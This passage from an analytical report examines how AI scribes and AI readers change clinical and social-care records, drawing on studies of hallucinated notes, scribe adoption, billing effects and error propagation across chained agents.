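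A clinic can't copy this rule directly, because the agent needs the profile to interpret records that are ambiguous without it. But the clinic can instruct the agent to stop using any profile row that the records contradict and to report the contradiction. If the hospital list stopped in March 2025 according to Elm Road's profile, but the agent finds an entry from last week, someone has probably repaired the link.

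Other warnings can be automatic. The software described in *Codified Context* (2026) alerts the agent when code has changed but its description has not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a document that stores a fingerprint of its source material, so that any change to the source is visible. *Agent READMEs* (2025) recommends version numbers, a log of changes, and the same review that programmers give to other important files. A clinic could use similar methods to track changes to its forms and templates.

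An agent would have to count entries to notice a change in recording habits. Suppose 150 patients join the Elm Road clinic each quarter and reception normally records an allergy for 12% of them, or 18. The clinic could investigate whenever a quarter has fewer than ten allergy entries. Chance would cause a false alarm in less than 2% of quarters, while a fall to 4% would trigger the check about nine times in ten. Someone would still have to find out whether reception had stopped asking or the new patients had fewer allergies, because the count can't distinguish the two.

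### Habits that staff would rather not write down

Some of the most useful rows would be awkward to write. It would help an agent to know that nurses on a ward fill in the hourly checks at the end of the shift, but the same row would help a lawyer for an injured patient. A police force might not want to document that its officers often leave harassment out of the crime system. Staff who keep ghost charts, as at the Canadian clinics, would have to describe them in writing.

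Careful wording can give the agent what it needs without accusing anyone, as in "Times on the hourly chart are accurate only to within a shift." An analyst can also estimate some habits from the time stamps, so that no nurse has to report on colleagues. Kirchdorfer and colleagues recommend limits on who can read and change each rule, which would keep sensitive rows away from people who don't need them. A court can still demand the profile, and in a clinic with two nurses everyone will know whom a row describes.

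An institution that learns of a dangerous habit in this way should correct the habit as well as warn the agent about it. But if managers use the first profile to discipline people, staff will describe the official procedure next time, and the agent will trust the records more than it should. To get honest answers, managers could promise staff in advance that nobody will be disciplined for describing an ordinary shortcut. They should still have someone compare the answers with the charts.

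## What happens to records when AI writes them and staff know that AI reads them?

Elm Road's profile describes how people at the clinic keep records. If the clinic starts using an AI scribe next month, the notes will change even though the patients and staff stay the same, and some rows of the profile will be wrong. Staff may also write differently if they learn that software will read their notes.

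### AI notes in social work

British social workers were early users of AI software that records a conversation and drafts an official document from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied its use in 17 councils in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, describes the study in the CELCIS webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the software. The others were with council managers who buy or evaluate it and with outside experts. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care.

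Most of the users saved time. Some halved the time they spent on documents, and others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Some saved no time because they checked every line of the draft. Several felt the notes contained things they would have forgotten. According to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one user could now see four times as many people a month.

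They also found serious errors. One draft included a claim that a client had suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned. The social worker noticed and deleted the claim. Other errors reached the files, including wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat in a child's record. Some drafts focused on the weather or a pet when the main point of the conversation was that the parents' arguments were distressing the child.

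No interviewee reported leaving such errors in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' work. Interviews can't show how common the errors are. Parker (2026) points out in *Scribe and prejudice?*, also from the institute, that the tools may still produce notes as good as, or better than, those of an overworked social worker. Most councils can't tell, because they tend to measure time saved and not the quality of the records.

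An invented statement is a new kind of problem for an agent. A mistaken allergy entry is usually based on a real event, such as a childhood rash, but the suicidal thoughts were not based on anything anyone had said. Even an agent that knew all about the council's record-keeping habits would have had no reason to doubt the entry.

### What changes in the notes

Research on AI scribes in medicine has concentrated on time and burnout. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, though results varied widely and most of the studies were weak. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual note-writing. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes improved some measures of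 burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (September 2026), a before-and-after study at several hospitals, covered note quality as well as time and found that a scribe reduced the burden of documentation. Other changes at the hospitals during the same period could have contributed to that reduction.

In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed family doctors' work before and after the doctors got an AI scribe. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but the notes were longer. The summaries often missed non-verbal cues, and doctors had to review each one. The notes contained more signs (what the doctor observes) and more plans, but fewer symptoms (what the patient reports). An agent that compared the two periods could wrongly conclude that patients were reporting fewer symptoms.

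People may still write better notes than AI. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a 2026 comparison of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored the human notes higher. The gap may be smaller in a real clinic, where doctors are tired and have less time to write than volunteers in a study.

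At most sites, AI writes only some of the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that physicians in a Stanford emergency department used a scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 visits, and that the patients in those visits were somewhat younger than the rest. The Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff to use its AI tool, but only about 300 use it regularly. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study would not record people with paranoia, and some worried about recording children who had been through police interviews.

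A site like this has two recording practices at once, and which one applies can depend on the case. If a(W) is the share of cases with facts W in which staff use the scribe, then

P_s(R|W) = a(W) × P_scribe(R|W) + (1 − a(W)) × P_staff(R|W)

In an invented example, a council's social workers use an AI scribe on 80% of home visits to ordinary families but only 20% of visits to families who distrust recording. When a child's bedroom is damp, the scribe's notes mention it 90% of the time and the social workers' own notes 60%. The damp is therefore on file for 84% of affected children in ordinary families and 66% in distrustful ones. An agent reading the files would find damp less often among the distrustful families even if it were equally common in both groups.

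### Two models, two kinds of blank

The choice of model also affects what a blank means. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) at the American health company Optum gave two models the same instructions and had them draft notes from the same 250 artificial consultations. One was GPT-4.1, the frontier model in the comparison. The other was a small Gemma model that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on 9,250 consultations and their notes.

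GPT-4.1 added an average of 3.44 lines per note that marked information as missing, such as "Past Medical History: Not documented". The small model added none. It also headed its sections "S", "O", "A" and "P" in every note, as its training notes did, although the instructions asked for "Subjective", "Objective", "Assessment" and "Plan". It probably also learned from those training notes to leave missing information unmentioned.

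These lines could help an agent by showing that the conversation didn't cover a subject. They could also mislead it, because the patient's history may be elsewhere in the EHR. If a clinic switched from GPT-4.1 to the small model, the lines would disappear from its notes even if doctors kept asking the same questions, and an agent that had learned to rely on them would have to treat blanks differently.

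The lines also account for part of GPT-4.1's higher completeness score, which was 98.5% against the small model's 95.2%. The collection's reference notes scored only 82.5% because they are more selective. When an AI judge sent the small model's notes back for revision, completeness rose in 176 of 183 cases, but in 165 the wording moved further from the reference notes. Developers who reward completeness may therefore get notes that list everything. Colleagues on Mr Wood's ward could learn something from what a doctor had chosen to mention, and they would lose some of that information if the notes listed everything.

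GPT-4.1 produced no note for two of the consultations because the provider's content filter rejected them. Both involved trauma and self-harm. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but gaps of this kind would be concentrated among patients whose records matter a great deal.

### Do AI notes lead to higher bills?

Because American billing rules reward some kinds of documentation, a scribe could change the diagnosis codes and billing levels that an agent reads, as well as the notes. Some evidence suggests that scribes raise income. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system that combined AI drafts with a virtual scribe. Within 50 days, its primary care clinicians had better "financial productivity", which could reflect more visits, higher charges per visit or both.

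A larger study at five American academic centres points to more visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* puts the extra revenue from seeing more patients at $167 a month for each clinician who adopted a scribe. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* gives the increase as 0.49 visits a week, or about two a month, so each extra visit brought in roughly $79. A clinician could earn that from ordinary visits without any change in billing levels. But the $167 covers only the extra visits, so it doesn't rule out higher charges for the others. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) points out that the study also did not assess the quality of the notes.

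AI scribes could raise or lower bills. A longer note may mention a condition that the doctor used to treat without listing, and a coder can then bill for it. In the Amazon experiment, a few automated questions improved billing codes much more than they improved the notes. But American doctors can choose the billing level of an office visit by the total time they spend on it that day, including writing the note, so faster notes could lower some bills. Researchers would have to compare the codes for similar visits with and without a scribe to find out which effect is larger.

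If AI scribes add codes, a clinic's patients will appear to get sicker on the day it starts using one, much as Medicare patients appeared to get sicker after moving to regions where doctors diagnose more. Even if the extra codes are correct, they could mislead an agent about the trend in patients' health.

### Notes that therapists wrote for a model

The clearest evidence that people write differently for an AI reader comes from KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Its occupational therapists jot down "scratch notes" during a session, as private memory aids that nobody normally saves, and later turn them into a formal note. In a pilot, ten therapists gave their scratch notes to a model, which drafted the formal note. They used Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks, then a small Llama model for another three. The centre's technical team had trained the Llama model on thousands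 of the centre's old notes.

For *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) interviewed these therapists before and after the pilot, along with ten colleagues who had not taken part. Therapists at the centre could often write substantial scratch notes, while those who worked in classrooms wrote a few words or relied on memory.

Many of them did not trust the model with their usual jottings. Some wrote a second, fuller set of notes just for the model, and some wrote a nearly finished document and used the model to format it. The extra writing often cancelled out the time saved. One therapist went back to writing notes without the model half to three-quarters of the time.

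The models also changed what the notes meant. When a therapist wrote that a child was anxious, the draft could read that the child "has anxiety", which turns an observation from one afternoon into something like a diagnosis. Another therapist had recorded only what others reported, and the draft presented some of it as the therapist's own observation. An agent that reads such a note will misjudge who saw what, even if every event in it happened.

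This was a small pilot, and the therapists were writing for a model that drafts notes, not for an agent that might search the chart years later. They also knew they would see the result within minutes and have to correct it. Staff who never see what an agent does with their notes have less reason to adapt.

### What else may change

Staff write with a reader in mind, so a new reader should change what they write. The rest of this argument is inference because there is little direct evidence so far. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one senior doctor predicted that they would present assessments and plans more systematically to help trainees, nurses and the scribe. Another pointed out that handovers from the operating theatre to intensive care currently leave no record, so a scribe could create one.

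| What staff may start to do | What it would do to the record |
|---|---|
| Spell out what a colleague would infer, such as the fever in Mr Wood's note | An agent would find more by searching. |
| Say examination findings aloud so that the scribe includes them | Notes would contain more findings, but perhaps fewer suspicions that a doctor would not voice in front of the patient. |
| Use words that set off an automated check, or avoid them | The words would become weaker evidence about the patient. |
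| Move doubts and sensitive remarks to phone calls or private notes | The official record would look more certain than the staff are. |

The first two changes seem the most likely, since the therapists and the intensive care doctor described something similar. The second could also be large, since doctors in the Amazon audit left many findings unspoken.

The third would require a stronger motive. A doctor who knows that ChatEHR searches charts for hospice candidates might describe a patient's decline in plain terms to get a review, or describe it vaguely if the family isn't ready for that conversation. Both could be good care. But the automation would then partly detect what doctors want it to do, and a test on charts written before its launch would not show this.

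Patients and clients may also change what they say when they know they are being recorded. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that a recording device could change the atmosphere of a conversation with a child. If the child says less as a result, even a perfect transcript will contain less information.

### A splint that nobody applied

Fox and colleagues, who tested AI judges on medical notes, have also run 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of these consultations, a test scenario with no real patient. The clinician suggests a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, then decides on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

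Here is how that sentence could become evidence in a hospital that uses AI at every stage. Only the first step has happened, and only in a test.

1. The scribe writes that the clinician applied a thumb splint. The clinician skims the note and signs it.
2. A billing agent reads the note and adds a charge for the splint.
3. The patient comes back, still in pain. An agent that summarises the chart finds the splint in both the note and the bill, and reports that splinting did not help.
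4. The scribe for the second visit receives this summary as background and includes it in the history.
5. An agent that drafts referrals tells a surgeon that splinting has failed, and the surgeon considers an operation sooner.

The chart now mentions the splint in five documents, all of which stem from one misunderstood remark. Even the bill is not independent evidence of a splint, because the billing agent knew only what the note said. Staff could still catch the error, for instance if the clinician at step 4 asked the patient about the splint and learned that there never was one.

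AI is already used to write records and, separately, to retrieve information from them. AI scribes connected to an electronic health record can fill in parts of it directly, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. A speaker in another talk published by CELCIS lists writing up meetings and retrieving information from case systems among the current uses of AI in social work.

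Errors can build up if each new note starts from the last one. Let x be the average number of false statements in a patient's latest note. At every visit, staff delete a share d of the old ones, and the scribe adds 0.2 new ones that staff don't notice:

x_next = (1 − d) × x + 0.2

| Share of old errors that staff delete at each visit | After 1 note | After 5 notes | After 20 notes | In the long run |
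|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The long-run figure is 0.2 / d, where d is the share of old errors that staff delete. Raising that share from 10% to 20% therefore helps as much as halving the scribe's mistakes. But checking the draft against the recording of the visit can reveal only new errors, because the recording does not cover the old ones.

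Doctors created the same loop long ago by copying notes by hand. Automation gives people fewer chances to object, and the models that replace them often accept false statements in a chart. A second model may not be an independent check, since AI judges tend to favour text their own model wrote. Fatehi and colleagues avoided this by using a judge model from a different company.

It would help if the next reader could tell which words came from AI. *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)* describes a British government tool, still in development, for inspectors of children's homes. The tool is meant to store its suggestions separately from the inspector's text. In Dumfries and Galloway, social workers edit the AI draft and then copy it into the council's case system. Unless they label the text, it will look like any other social worker's note to an agent that searches the system.

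### Will shared tools make sites more alike?

A few products now reach many sites. One transcription tool was in use in 85 British councils in 2025, and CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 98% of family doctors have access to AI transcription through a single platform, though they may not all use it. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that the tools English councils are piloting summarise assessments into standardised templates. Shared tools and standardised templates should make notes from different places look more alike.

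British public services already use several AI products to write records. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) names separate ones for the justice system, hospital discharge and local councils. The products may differ in accuracy and bias, but councils have no detailed comparison of them, according to Parker. Social workers might find a slight but persistent gender bias in one product's summaries harder to spot than a plain mistake. Some councils ban the tools for statutory work and some police forces ban them in joint meetings, while others allow these uses.

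The same AI scribe can produce different records for different clinicians, even at one site. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study from Singapore, each of the nine clinicians used their own preset instructions. A model trained on a site's old notes, like the one at KidsAbility, may also preserve that site's record-keeping habits.

Nobody seems to have compared the records of several sites before and after they adopted a shared tool, so the net effect is uncertain. Most likely, wording and layout will converge while content stays different. An AI scribe used at two clinics can make their notes look identical, but it can't record a question that one clinic's doctors never ask. Language models already handle varied wording fairly well, so uniform notes would remove the differences that cause agents the least trouble, along with some visible signs that the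 two clinics work differently.

Shared tools could also change record-keeping at many sites at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a large academic health system could launch a scribe everywhere at the same time. With such a launch, the kind of note an agent reads would change overnight. A supplier's update could do the same at dozens of councils, and staff might not know about it.

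When evaluators choose where to test an agent, they would have to consider whether the sites share an AI scribe. Ten councils with their own ways of writing records provide ten fairly separate tests. If all ten use the same scribe, a fault in it will affect every result in the same direction, and averaging over the councils won't remove the resulting error.
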